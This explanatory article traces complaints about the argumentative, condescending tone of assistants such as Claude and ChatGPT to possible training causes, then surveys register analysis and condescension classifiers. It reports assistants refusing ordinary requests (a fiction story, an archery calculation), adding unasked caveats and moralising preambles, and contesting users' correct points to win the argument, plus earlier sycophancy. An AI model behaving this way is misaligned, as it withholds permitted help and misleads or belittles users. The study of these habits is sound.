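# Tracing an AI assistant's argumentative style to genres in its pretraining data

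## The complaint about tone, and the explanations offered

An AI assistant such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of human writing, including books, news, computer code and a great deal of argument from web forums. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text. Both steps shape how the assistant talks, so users who dislike its tone wonder which step is responsible and, if it is the first, which part of the human writing.

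To explain the style with evidence, an investigator has to measure it, find when it first appears in training, compare it with the kinds of text that might have supplied it, estimate which documents mattered, and ideally retrain a model without the suspect text to see whether the habit goes away. Researchers have methods for each step, but nobody seems to have completed them all for an assistant that people actually use, so the public discussion has relied mostly on guesses, some of them good.

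### What the users object to

In June 2026, Bram Cohen, who designed the BitTorrent file-sharing protocol, published one of the bluntest complaints, *Why Is Claude Turning Into An Asshole?* He dates the trouble to Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April. He found the next version, Opus 4.8, a bit better, but found Fable, the one after that, insufferable.

He gives a usefully specific list of habits. Claude treats an ordinary exchange as a dispute between two sides. It adds caveats about things the user never said and raises small, irrelevant points of wording, without using the word "technically", which would concede that the main point stands. These habits get worse when the user turns out to be right, for instance after telling the model to search the web for recent news that it has been denying. In each further reply, Claude then adds a new, less relevant distinction, as if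 to have the last word, and describes the exchange as a debate that the user had agreed to.

Cohen also ran a small check. He asked Fable a question and got an answer he thought obnoxious, then asked the older Opus 4.6 the same question and got a bland but reasonable one. When he told Opus 4.6 what Fable had written, trying not to hint at the verdict he wanted, it in effect called Fable's answer obnoxious too. This is better than nothing, since the judgement doesn't come from the person who was annoyed. But Opus 4.6 had just answered the same question, so it was comparing another model's text with its own. Cohen also picked the questions himself and doesn't say how many he tried. A fairer version would use questions chosen by someone else and show both replies, unlabelled, to a judge that had written neither.

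ChatGPT drew similar complaints. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reported that users on Reddit said its soothing phrases made them feel "infantilized", and that some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a new version on 3 March, conceded that the previous one, GPT-5.2 Instant, could seem preachy and overbearing and could make unwarranted assumptions about what users meant or felt. In one of its examples, a user asks why love is so hard to find in San Francisco, and the old model opens by assuring the user that they are not broken.

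A user of OpenAI's community forum complained about the new version in a post titled *GPT-5.3 Instant — Sycophantic Contradiction*, describing a pattern very close to Cohen's. When the user writes that something holds "in certain cases", the model replies that the user is "only half right" because it does not hold in all cases. The model treats the qualified statement as an absolute claim, then corrects it by repeating the user's own qualification. Its consistently friendly tone seems to have made this worse.

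All of these are anecdotes from people who noticed something and chose which replies to report, and they contradict each other. In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), a reviewer who had also met more resistance put Opus 4.7 among the versions with the fewest problems and Sonnet 4.6 among those with the most. Cohen, however, calls Sonnet 4.6 the best version to talk to about anything human. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, describes a trend towards confrontation that began with Opus 4.7 and continued into Opus 5, but adds that Fable is much less annoying to people who mind confrontation, which reverses Cohen's ranking. Gizmodo's *Claude Got an ‘Honesty’ Upgrade* judged that the critics of Opus 4.8 were probably not the majority.

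After Sonnet 5 flatly refused to help with a short story about aliens and religion, the Android Authority reviewer opened a new conversation with the same model, used the same prompts, and got the story without any objection. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a single reply, or a screenshot of one, is weak evidence of a model's habits.

Some of the tone may also come from the setting rather than from training. Brian Lui, one of dozens of users whose reactions Mowshowitz collected in *Claude Opus 4.8*, got the pushback in incognito mode but not when the model's memory of earlier chats was switched on. A user of Opus 5 found it relaxed when using it through the programmers' interface and suspected the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. According to Mowshowitz, Opus 5's system prompt ran to 200,000 characters.

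### Register, genre and style

These users object mostly to the manner of the replies, which linguists can describe in terms of *register*, the pattern of linguistic features that goes with a situation of use. Suppose a piece of code gives a wrong result whenever its input list is empty. A programmer reviewing a colleague's change to the code might write, "This breaks on an empty list. Did you test it?" In a chat with a friend, the same programmer might write, "hmm, I think it goes weird if the list's empty?" A reference manual would read, "The function returns an incorrect value if the input list is empty." The information is the same each time, but the features differ in ways one can count. The review has a question aimed at "you", the chat message has a hesitation, an "I think" and a contraction, and the manual mentions no people.

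A *genre* is a recognised kind of text, such as a mailing-list post, a news report or a recipe. For tracing purposes, one can collect texts of a genre in bulk and measure their register. Register can vary within a genre. A single mailing list, for example, holds patch reviews, release announcements and notes of thanks, which read quite differently.

*Style* here means the habits that a writer or speaker carries from one situation to another. In these terms, Cohen's complaint is that a register suited to disputes has become Claude's style, so Claude uses it even when nobody is disputing anything.

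The complaints mix two things that need separate terms. The *argumentative register* consists of the features of replies that contest, correct or qualify what the other person said. *Condescension* is language that treats the addressee as less knowing or less competent than the speaker. A reviewer who asks "Did you test it?" is using the argumentative register but is not necessarily being condescending. Telling a calm user to take a breath is condescending, even though it disputes nothing the user said. Cohen's list is mainly about the argumentative register, while the complaints about GPT-5.2 Instant are mainly about condescension. The two may not have the same source.

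### The stages of training

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the developer feeds the model a very large text collection. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After trillions of these adjustments, the model has learned grammar and facts. It has also learned registers, because register is a strong clue to what comes next. A text that begins like a patch review, for example, will probably continue like one.

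The result is the *base model*, which has no settled voice. It will continue a condolence letter with condolences and a flame war with abuse. If it is given only a question, it may answer or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

*Finetuning* covers all the training after pretraining. In its simpler form, supervised finetuning, the developer trains the model to predict example replies. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scorer can be a person, another model, or an automatic test that checks whether code runs. A habit can develop at this stage even if nobody wrote an example of it. If the scorers tend to prefer replies that find a flaw, such replies will become more common, even when there is no flaw to find.

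Developers say little about the details of training. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic trained an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, on public web data and on non-public data from third parties, paid contractors, users who had not opted out and the company's internal operations. Anthropic then finetuned the model using reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. The summary doesn't break the data down by genre.

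### Cohen's four explanations

Cohen suspects, first, that Claude has too many guardrails, meaning the training and filters meant to keep a model from helping with harmful things. On this account, Claude learned to treat requests as attempts to trick it, and this distrust spread to conversations unrelated to safety. As evidence, he mentions that he was switched from Fable to an Opus model after asking about responsible disclosure, the practice of reporting security flaws discreetly before publishing them. He also wonders whether Anthropic added the guardrails hastily in a failed attempt to avoid the US export controls that had just hit Fable.

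Fable did have strict guardrails. *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), written on the day of the model's release, 9 June, notes that they triggered often enough for Anthropic to add new mechanisms to its API to handle them. But a filter outside the model causes the switch to another model, so the switch is little evidence of how training affected the model's manners. Haste over Fable in June also cannot explain a change that Cohen himself noticed in a model from April. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5 had about 85% fewer unnecessary refusals than Fable, yet an unusually large number of people disliked talking to it. If the suspicion that produces refusals also produced the quarrelling, we would expect both to fall together.

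For ChatGPT, the guardrail explanation looks stronger. OpenAI grouped the refusals with the moralising preambles and said that it had reduced both. Its example is a question about the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant offers to teach the physics but begins by explaining at length what it will not calculate, while GPT-5.3 Instant asks for the weight of the arrow.

The second explanation is clumsy training against sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Cohen thinks a developer who simply trains a model to agree less will get one that objects for the sake of objecting. He would rather train it to say "technically" when a minor point is wrong but the main point is right, and to drop "I'd like to gently push back", which he considers passive-aggressive.

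A fair amount of circumstantial evidence supports this explanation. In a study of the personal guidance that people seek from Claude, Anthropic found sycophantic replies in 25% of conversations about relationships. It wrote synthetic training data based on the kinds of situations that produced these replies, used the data to train Opus 4.7, and found that the new model's rate in such conversations was half that of Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell in domains the training had not targeted. Opus 4.7 is the version in which Cohen first noticed the arguing. *Opus 4.7 is Terse* (2026), from the newsletter The Closing Window, cites release notes for that version that announce a more direct tone and less validation of the user. One customer on the launch page, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, praised the model's "more opinionated perspective". Anthropic then trained Opus 4.8 for honesty, and a Redditor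 quoted by Gizmodo complained that every response now came with "a little asterisk".

Several of the users in Mowshowitz's collection reached the same diagnosis on their own. Ben Herzog called the habit "negative sycophancy". When Herzog conceded that an original idea had been flawed, the model began to find merit in it, again taking the opposite side. Mowshowitz had not encountered the problem personally, but also thought that Anthropic had pushed quite far toward honesty and away from sycophancy, with side effects that many people dislike.

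Finetuning alone can change a model's tone and also make it less accurate. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute used supervised finetuning to make five existing models warmer, leaving the pretraining text unchanged. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (University of Oxford, 2026) reports that the warm models made more mistakes than the originals across more than 400,000 responses. However, the experiment tested added warmth, and it does not show that finetuning in the opposite direction produces pedantry. Cohen's own ranking also does not fit very well with the idea that finetuning causes pedantry, since Opus 4.8 came after yet more training of this kind and he found it slightly easier to get on with.

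Cohen's third suggestion, the only one that points to a genre, is that Anthropic may have trained Claude on too many Reddit conversations, or possibly on exchanges between its own employees, in which everything is a flame war and everybody wants the last word. He expects this to be hard to fix, because somebody would have to remove the bad conversations and then find better ones, and forums that are pompous and passive-aggressive "with an intellectual veneer" would not be suitable replacements.

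The proposed sources are plausible, since Anthropic used both web pages and internal data to train an earlier Claude, but they don't by themselves explain why the rudeness appeared in April 2026. Language models have been trained on this kind of web text for years, including the ones Cohen found polite. Some users in Mowshowitz's collection believe that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are the same base model with different finetuning, and one of them includes Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz, who has no inside information, says a shared base model is possible. If 4.6 and 4.7 share one, the polite version and the rude one were pretrained on the same text, and something after pretraining must have made the difference. The rude manner could still have come from flame wars in that text.

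The last explanation is the emphasis on coding, which Cohen regards as clearly a contributing factor. Developers have headline scores for programming but not for conversation, and the money is in programming, so they focus training there and conversation suffers. Fable would then argue partly because it misunderstands users and objects to something they didn't say. Cohen says it even loses track of whom a pronoun refers to. The complaint about GPT-5.3 Instant ends with much the same diagnosis, that the model corrects users because it fails to recognise what they meant. Mowshowitz offers a related speculation about Opus 5, that its training concentrated on bounded tasks directed by another model and that this had side effects on its personality.

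### The claim about programmers' forums

Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, drew a different link between code and tone in a thread about the Oxford study *Making AI chatbots friendly leads to mistakes and support of conspiracy theories* (2026). One said that coding models are much less agreeable than chat models. Another, mghackerlady, was "90 percent sure" that this came from training on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and on the LKML, the mailing list where Linux kernel developers review each other's patches. The second commenter added that even ordinary models change their tone completely when the question is technical.

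Commenting on a study about over-friendly chatbots, mghackerlady praised the coding agents as "better in that way". This claim is more testable than Cohen's because the commenter names two sources that anyone can collect and says when the style should appear. Cohen blames the amount of effort that goes into making models good at programming, while the commenter credits the prose that programmers write to one another. A developer could increase either one without increasing the other.

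### What each explanation predicts

Three observations would help tell these accounts apart. One is whether a base model already produces the style when the preceding text looks like a user talking to an assistant. If the style came from pretraining text, the base model should produce it readily; if finetuning created it, the base model should show little of it. Outsiders cannot query Claude's base models, so this test needs either the developer's help or a substitute model.

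Another question is whether the style gets stronger on technical questions. The anecdotes suggest it doesn't. In Mowshowitz's collection, Pat Woozey called Opus 4.8 combative in chat but all right in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and another user said much the same. But people mostly give instructions when coding and state opinions when chatting, so there may be less to contradict in coding sessions. A proper test would keep the form of the request fixed and vary the topic.

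The last question is whether the style arrives suddenly with a new version. Cohen describes a break at Opus 4.7, while the programmer Steve Yegge, also in Mowshowitz's collection, describes a steady decline since Opus 4.5. Release notes are an uncertain guide. Those for Opus 4.7 mentioned tone, but Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists changes in thinking effort, safety filters and chart reading, and none in tone. A better test would be to ask successive versions the same questions, many times each, and count how often the style appears.

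| Explanation | Already in the base model? | Stronger on technical questions? | Sudden with a new version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess guardrails | No | Only on risky ones, such as security or biology | Yes, when safety training changes |
| Clumsy training against sycophancy | No | No; strongest where the user states an opinion or shows work | Yes, when that training changes |
| Flame wars in the training text | Yes, if the text was in pretraining | No; strongest on contested topics | Only if the text mix changes or finetuning stops holding the habit down |
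| Training dominated by coding | No | No; worst in everyday conversation | More likely gradual, as the share of coding grows |
| Prose from Stack Overflow and the Linux kernel mailing list | Yes | Yes | Only if the text mix changes or finetuning stops holding the habit down |

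## Measuring register by counting grammatical features

Counting how often a manner of speaking appears in a model's replies requires a definition that a program can apply. Linguists have had one for register since 1988, when Douglas Biber published *Variation across Speech and Writing*. Biber compared 23 registers of English without deciding beforehand which features would distinguish them. His method, *multidimensional analysis*, counts dozens of grammatical features in every text and then looks for groups of features that rise and fall together. Researchers now apply it to language models, mostly to measure how much the models' prose differs from human prose. Their results bear on the complaints about tone, but somewhat indirectly.

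### From counts to dimensions

Biber's list has 67 features, most of them grammatical, such as past-tense verbs, contractions, passives, questions and second-person pronouns. A program tags each word with its part of speech, counts the features, and converts most of the counts into rates per 1,000 words so that texts of different lengths can be compared.

The analyst can't simply add these rates up, because common features would swamp rare ones. A text might contain 200 nouns per 1,000 words but only two questions. The analyst therefore standardises each rate against a reference corpus, a collection of texts that supplies the norms:

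*z* = (rate in this text − mean rate in the reference corpus) ÷ standard deviation in the reference corpus

A *z*-score of 0 means the feature is as frequent as usual, and +1 means it is one standard deviation more frequent. On this scale, a few extra questions can count as much as dozens of extra nouns.

The next step is *factor analysis*, which starts from the correlations between all pairs of features across the texts. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, tend to be frequent in the same texts, because stories are mostly about what other people did. Legal contracts have few of either. Factor analysis replaces a group of features that vary together with a single variable, called a factor, and gives each feature a *loading*, a number that shows how strongly the feature is associated with the factor. Past-tense verbs load at 0.90 on Biber's storytelling factor and third-person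 pronouns at 0.73. A feature with a negative loading tends to be scarce in texts where the features with positive loadings are common.

The analyst, not the software, names each factor, by looking at which features occur together and working out what they do for a speaker or writer. Linguists call the named factor a *dimension*. Because the name is an interpretation, the features are a better guide to what the dimension measures.

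According to *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019), Biber found seven factors. Later researchers generally use six, since the seventh has almost nothing in it except the verbs "seem" and "appear". The features below come from the full list of loadings that Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) reprint in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*

| Dimension | High scores | Low scores | Main features that raise the score | Main features that lower it |
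|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | Private verbs ("think", "know"), contractions, "I", "you", hedges, questions | Nouns, long words, prepositions, adjectives before nouns |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, third-person pronouns | None listed |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalisations | Adverbs, especially of time and place |
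| 4 | Overt expression of persuasion | Neutral exposition | Infinitives, "will", "should", "if", verbs of urging | None listed |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives, linking words such as "therefore" | None listed |
| 6 | Elaboration on the spot, as in unplanned speech | Tightly integrated information | "That" clauses after verbs, demonstratives | None listed |

Nominalisations are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" or "robustness".

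### Scoring a text

To place a text on a dimension, the analyst adds the *z*-scores of the features with positive loadings and subtracts those of the features with negative loadings, as the University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* explains:

dimension score = (sum of *z* for positive features) − (sum of *z* for negative features)

In this version, the loadings determine only which features to include and the sign of each, and every included feature has the same weight. Nieth and colleagues describe a variant that multiplies each feature by its loading.

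Suppose a model writes a 500-word reply and we want its score on Dimension 1. To keep the example short, we use only six of the dimension's 28 features. The counts, means and standard deviations are invented.

| Feature | Sign of loading | Count in 500 words | Rate per 1,000 | Invented mean | Invented standard deviation | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-person pronouns | + | 15 | 30 | 10 | 10 | +2.0 |
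| Contractions | + | 4 | 8 | 14 | 20 | −0.3 |
| Private verbs | + | 12 | 24 | 18 | 12 | +0.5 |
| Nouns | − | 110 | 220 | 180 | 40 | +1.0 |
| Adjectives before nouns | − | 35 | 70 | 60 | 20 | +0.5 |
| Prepositions | − | 45 | 90 | 110 | 25 | −0.8 |

The positive features add up to 2.0 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 2.2, and the negative ones to 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. The score is 2.2 − 0.7 = +1.5, so the text is a little more involved than average.

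But the reply scores +1.5 only because it uses the word "you" so often. With "you" at its usual rate, it would score −0.5, slightly on the informational side. A reply that is mildly chatty in every respect could also score +1.5 and would read quite differently. Explaining why an assistant sounds the way it does therefore requires looking at the individual features as well as the total.

### What the counts show about language models

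In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) looked mainly at individual features. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each of 12,000 human texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared each continuation with what the human author had written next. Some models refused or produced unusable text, which left 8,290 texts that all six had continued.

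GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", at 5.3 times the human rate, and nominalisations at 2.1 times the human rate. The effect sizes (the average difference divided by its standard deviation) were 1.38 and 1.23, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. *Instruction-tuned* models, which developers had finetuned to follow instructions, differed from human rates much more than the two base models in the study did.

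*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) uses Biber's dimensions to compare 16 models with human writing in English and Czech. The human texts come from BE21, a multi-genre corpus of 500 samples of recent British English, and from 676 samples in Koditex, a similar Czech corpus. Each model received the first 500 words of a sample and continued it, and the study compared the continuation with the rest of the human text, about 1,500 words in English. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) describes the two corpora made from these continuations. The English corpus averages 864,000 tokens per model and the Czech one 768,000.

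People don't keep to one register throughout a text either. The later parts of the English samples scored 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1 than the openings, so a model that drifted the same way would be imitating its source correctly. The benchmark allows for this by comparing the model with the later part of the human text, and by dividing the result by a measure of how much human texts vary between their two parts:

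*b* = (average of human continuation score − model continuation score) ÷ (standard error of the difference between the two human parts)

The total for a model, *B*, is the square root of the sum of the squared *b* values across all dimensions. These numbers make the differences look larger than they are. If the divisor is the standard error of a mean, as the term normally implies, then with 500 texts it is about 1/22 of a standard deviation. A *b* of 10 would then be a bit less than half the standard deviation of the ordinary difference between two parts of a human text.

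In English, most models' continuations were more informational and less abstract than the human ones, and used more explicit reference. Models matched the human texts best on Dimension 2, narrative, and Dimension 6, elaboration on the spot. They matched worst on Dimension 3, where every model shifted towards explicit reference, many of them a long way. The counts by Reinhart and colleagues support this direction, which might otherwise be in doubt because Milička and colleagues list the poles of the dimension in the opposite order from Biber's loadings. Instruction-tuned models overuse nominalisations and phrases joined by "and", both of which raise the score on Dimension 3.

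The models' prose has more nouns and fewer instances of "I think" and "you", which makes it less like any kind of conversation, including a quarrel. One wouldn't expect this if flame wars had set the models' default style. The evidence is weak, however, because the models were continuing documents instead of answering users, and all of them are older than the versions that drew complaints in 2026.

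Comparing base and instruction-tuned models is more informative. Llama 3.1 is the cleanest case because Meta released it in both forms. In English, the base version came closer to human style than any other model, with a total shift about as large as the difference between two parts of a human text. The instruction-tuned version did much worse on some texts, which clustered around −30 on Dimension 1. Scores that extreme may partly reflect broken output.

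OpenAI's davinci-002, an older base model, did very well on Dimension 3, where most others failed. Milička and colleagues give two likely reasons: it had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and its training text dates from before model output became common on the web. This result alone doesn't show how much each reason contributed. But Llama's base version did best overall even though its training cutoff is much later and its text may well include model output, which suggests that finetuning is the main cause.

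A third comparison sets GPT-3.5 Turbo in "completion mode", where the model simply continues a text, against the same model in chat mode. Fiction shifted considerably between the two, while press and academic writing hardly changed. Milička and colleagues' description of the corpora makes clear that the completion version was also instruction-tuned, so the result reflects a difference between two finetuned variants and doesn't show what finetuning did to a base model.

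No base model produced usable Czech, so the Czech half of the benchmark can't test the effect of finetuning. It does show that the models imitate Czech much less well than English. The lowest (best) Czech total was nearly 40, from Claude 3 Opus, and even the worst English totals were barely higher. Equal shifts would produce a Czech total about a third higher than an English one, because the Czech analysis has eight dimensions and more texts, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

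The benchmark also gives some support to the users who blamed Opus 5's system prompt for its manner. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT had used in 2023. With no change in training, the model's English style became closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with a short prompt.

### Does the assistant change register when it should?

Matching a register is easier when the model is continuing a text, because it has 500 words to imitate. Users more often name a kind of text and leave the model to infer the register. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, tested ChatGPT-3.5 in this way. They collected 50 argumentative essays by college students and 50 Wikipedia entries, then asked ChatGPT for essays and entries on the same topics. They did this with two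 different wordings, producing 200 ChatGPT texts to compare with the 100 human ones.

They began with 27 very common function words, such as "the", "of" and "not", and used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to find the main patterns in their rates. The human essays and Wikipedia entries hardly overlapped on the strongest pattern. The reported rank statistics imply that a randomly picked essay would score higher than a randomly picked entry about 98% of the time. For ChatGPT's essays and entries, the figure was 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

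That result came from prompts that asked for 1,000 words and, for the essays, told the model to pretend to be a college student. With plainer prompts, such as a request to write "a college argumentative essay" on the topic, ChatGPT's figure rose to 93%. Its two kinds of text still differed much less than the human ones on the next strongest pattern, with corresponding figures of 59% for ChatGPT and 94% for people. So ChatGPT still varied less between registers than people did, but the size of the gap depended heavily on a small change in prompt wording.

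Dentella and colleagues then ran a multidimensional analysis on the human texts and the 100 ChatGPT texts from the 1,000-word prompts. They derived three new dimensions from 20 frequent features rather than using Biber's, and together these accounted for about half the variation. On a dimension of information density, human essays scored differently from human Wikipedia entries, but ChatGPT's essays and entries both scored close to the human Wikipedia entries. ChatGPT's scores also varied less than the human scores on a narrative dimension.

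The remaining dimension separated ChatGPT from people in both registers. Nominalisations (−0.88) and phrases joined by "and" (−0.68) were at ChatGPT's end, while adverbs (0.59) and passives (0.54) were at the human end. Earlier studies of human texts had not regularly found this pattern.

Cohen similarly complains that Claude uses a register suited to one situation in others where it doesn't belong. But ChatGPT carried the manner of an encyclopaedia into student essays, and nobody in the study was arguing with ChatGPT. The study also covers only one model, from November 2023, and two kinds of fairly formal writing. It shows that such spillover happens and can be measured, but not whether an argumentative style spills over in the same way.

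### Choices that change the result

The most important decision in repeating these measurements on a current assistant is probably which prompts to use. A continuation prompt mainly tests whether a model can keep up a pattern. Nieth and colleagues instead described the situation, including the speakers and the topic, and let the model infer the register. Neither approach is ideal for the complaints at issue here, because users report quarrels after they have stated an opinion or corrected the model. The prompts should therefore be conversations in which a user does one of these things, along with matched ones in which the user only asks a question.

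Feature rates are also less reliable in short texts. Nieth and colleagues treat them as stable from about 400 tokens, and Dentella and colleagues considered ChatGPT's average of 672 words too short and asked for more. Many chat replies are far shorter. In a 100-word reply, a single question gives a rate of 10 per 1,000 words. Pooling many replies from the same model solves this problem but hides differences between them, so a model that is always curt could look the same as one that is pleasant in nine replies out of ten and extremely unpleasant in the tenth.

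A score of zero is the average for the reference corpus, so scores depend on which corpus is used. Biber's norms predate web forums and chatbots. A reply could seem conversational compared with his mix of texts but stiff compared with what people write when they help each other in a chat. Nieth and colleagues avoid this problem by standardising against human texts of the same register. For example, they compare a model's how-to articles with human ones from wikiHow. For an assistant, the equivalent reference texts would be replies that people wrote to similar questions.

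Finally, the analyst can apply the 1988 dimensions or derive new ones, and Lancaster University's online tool supports both. Using the 1988 dimensions makes results comparable across studies but can't reveal a pattern that Biber's texts didn't contain, such as the one that set ChatGPT apart from people. Deriving new dimensions can reveal such a pattern, but it makes results less comparable and requires a larger sample. CMU TextStat's *Introduction to the mda.biber R package*, a guide to software for deriving dimensions, recommends at least five texts per feature, or at least 335 texts for Biber's full list of 67 features.

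A fresh analysis can find dimensions that have no direct equivalent among Biber's six. For example, one of the eight Czech dimensions, which come from 137 features, reflects how much a text addresses its reader. Most of the models that Milička and colleagues tested shifted towards the low end of it. An analysis of English chat replies might produce a similar dimension, which would be closer to users' complaints than narrative or abstraction is.

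### Persuasion, argument and condescension

Biber's dimension "overt expression of persuasion" measures grammar that is common in advice as well as in argument, so a high score doesn't by itself show that a model argues too much. Six features raise the score: infinitives, modals of prediction such as "will", modals of necessity such as "should", conditional clauses with "if", verbs of urging such as "recommend", and auxiliaries separated from their verbs by an adverb, as in "should really try". Writers use these features to press somebody to do something or to set out what will happen if they don't. Nieth and colleagues found that human wikiHow articles, which are not usually considered combative, tended to score higher on this dimension than the models' versions.

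A correction may not affect the score. "That's only half right", for example, contains none of the six features. It would raise the score on Dimension 1, because it has a contraction, a demonstrative pronoun and "be" as the main verb, but so would "That's very kind". Negation, questions, hedges and emphatic words also load on Dimension 1, along with features common in friendly talk, so a heated exchange and a warm one can get similar scores. To measure the argumentative register, it makes more sense to count the relevant features separately and add some that Biber's list lacks, such as phrases that introduce a correction.

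Condescension is harder to measure this way because it depends on facts outside the grammar, such as what the addressee already knows. The sentence "If you want to understand this, you should read the whole paper" is helpful when said to a student who has asked for further reading, but condescending when said to the person who wrote the paper. Its grammatical features are identical in both cases, so it raises the persuasion score by the same amount.

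Condescension can also be very brief. One "take a breath" may spoil a 400-word reply for its reader, yet it barely changes the rate of any counted feature. Factor analysis picks up features that vary together across many texts, so it would probably miss such phrases, even in a new analysis of assistant replies, unless someone had first added a feature that marks them. To add that feature, researchers would already need a way to recognise condescension, and for that they train classifiers on examples that people have labelled.

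## Measuring condescension and confrontation

A classifier can only be as consistent as the labels it learns from. Two people who both find a reply rude may be reacting to different things, one to a patronising phrase and the other simply to the disagreement. Researchers therefore have at least two annotators label the same texts separately, then calculate how far they agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

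A κ (kappa) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance matters because condescension is rare. In a news corpus described below, the two main annotators agreed on 86% of the paragraphs. But they considered most of them harmless, so they would have agreed on about 77% by chance, and κ was only 0.41.

### Two corpora of condescending language

In *TalkDown*, Wang and Potts (2019) relied on Reddit users to identify condescension. They searched for replies that contained a word related to condescension and quoted part of the comment they were answering. This produced 66,000 pairs in which the replier may have called a specific passage condescending. Wang and Potts left out general accusations such as "You're so condescending", which aren't about any particular passage.

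Crowdworkers then labelled a sample of the pairs as condescending, not condescending or impossible to decide. Each worker first had to pass two training questions, with explanations of the right and wrong answers. Agreement was moderate (κ = 0.59), and 65.2% of the 4,992 usable examples were labelled condescending. But the workers could see the reply, and part of their job was to decide whether it really called the quoted passage condescending. That is easier than noticing condescension unprompted, so annotators who saw only the comment would probably agree less.

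Wang and Potts added random passages that nobody had called condescending and trained BERT, a small language model, to distinguish them from the condescending ones without access to the reply. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really are condescending) with recall (the share of condescending passages that the classifier flags). In a test with 20 harmless passages for each condescending one, F1 averaged over the two classes was 0.650 when BERT was given only the quoted passage and 0.684 when it was also given the preceding part of the comment. These averages make the classifier look better than it is, since calling everything harmless would score 0.488. For the condescending class alone, F1 must have been roughly 0.4.

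Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2020), in *Don't Patronize Me!*, studied how news stories describe vulnerable groups. They collected 10,637 paragraphs containing words such as "homeless", "refugee" or "disabled", and had two annotators mark each as clearly condescending, borderline or not condescending. Agreement between the two annotators (κ) was 0.41, rising to 0.61 when paragraphs that either had called borderline were excluded. A third annotator settled the cases in which the two directly contradicted each other. The final count was 995 condescending paragraphs.

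The annotators also sorted the condescending passages into seven categories. Two of these resemble behavior that people complain about in assistants: *presupposition*, in which the writer assumes something about people without evidence, and *authority voice*, in which the writer explains people's own situation to them or advises them on it. The annotators agreed least on authority voice, at 0.48. The best classifier, a variant of BERT called RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.71 at finding condescending paragraphs.

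Later scores vary a great deal, partly because researchers calculate them differently. *SemEval-2022 Task 4*, by Perez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, reports that 77 teams entered a competition based on the news dataset. The classifier in *Xu at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (Xu, 2022) came 26th with an F1 of 0.55. Its precision was 46% and its recall was 67%, so counting its flags would overstate the amount of condescension by about 45%. Xu also tried a model already trained to recognise toxic language, but condescension often sounds kind, so this wasn't much help. The model caught 85% of the condescending paragraphs, but three quarters of its flags were wrong. In *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026) still got only 0.53 with BERT on examples from the same dataset.

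*PclGPT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest scores, from a larger language model finetuned for the task. It scored 0.81 on the news paragraphs and 0.89 on TalkDown, while GPT-4 without finetuning scored 0.54 and 0.61. These appear to be averages over both classes, so they aren't comparable with Xu's 0.55. The TalkDown training data also joined each comment to its reply. In condescending examples, the reply contains a word related to condescension, so a model can do well by recognising the accusation.

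Neither corpus fits a chatbot that corrects an expert. The news paragraphs discuss people in the third person, whereas an assistant addresses the user directly. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues also excluded openly aggressive language, so their labels would miss a hostile reply. TalkDown is a closer fit because people wrote its comments to one another. However, the context it gives the classifier is the commenter's own earlier words, not the message that the commenter was answering.

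To label an assistant's reply such as "A p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true", an annotator has to know what the user wrote, what the user evidently knew and whether the user was right.

### Measures made for assistants

Another language model can grade the tone of replies quickly, but the scores depend on which traits its instructions group together. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) uses such a judge to score each reply's impoliteness from 0 to 100. The judge's definition of impoliteness includes a condescending tone, curtness and a lack of pleasantries, so a terse, correct answer and a cheerful, patronising one could get the same score.

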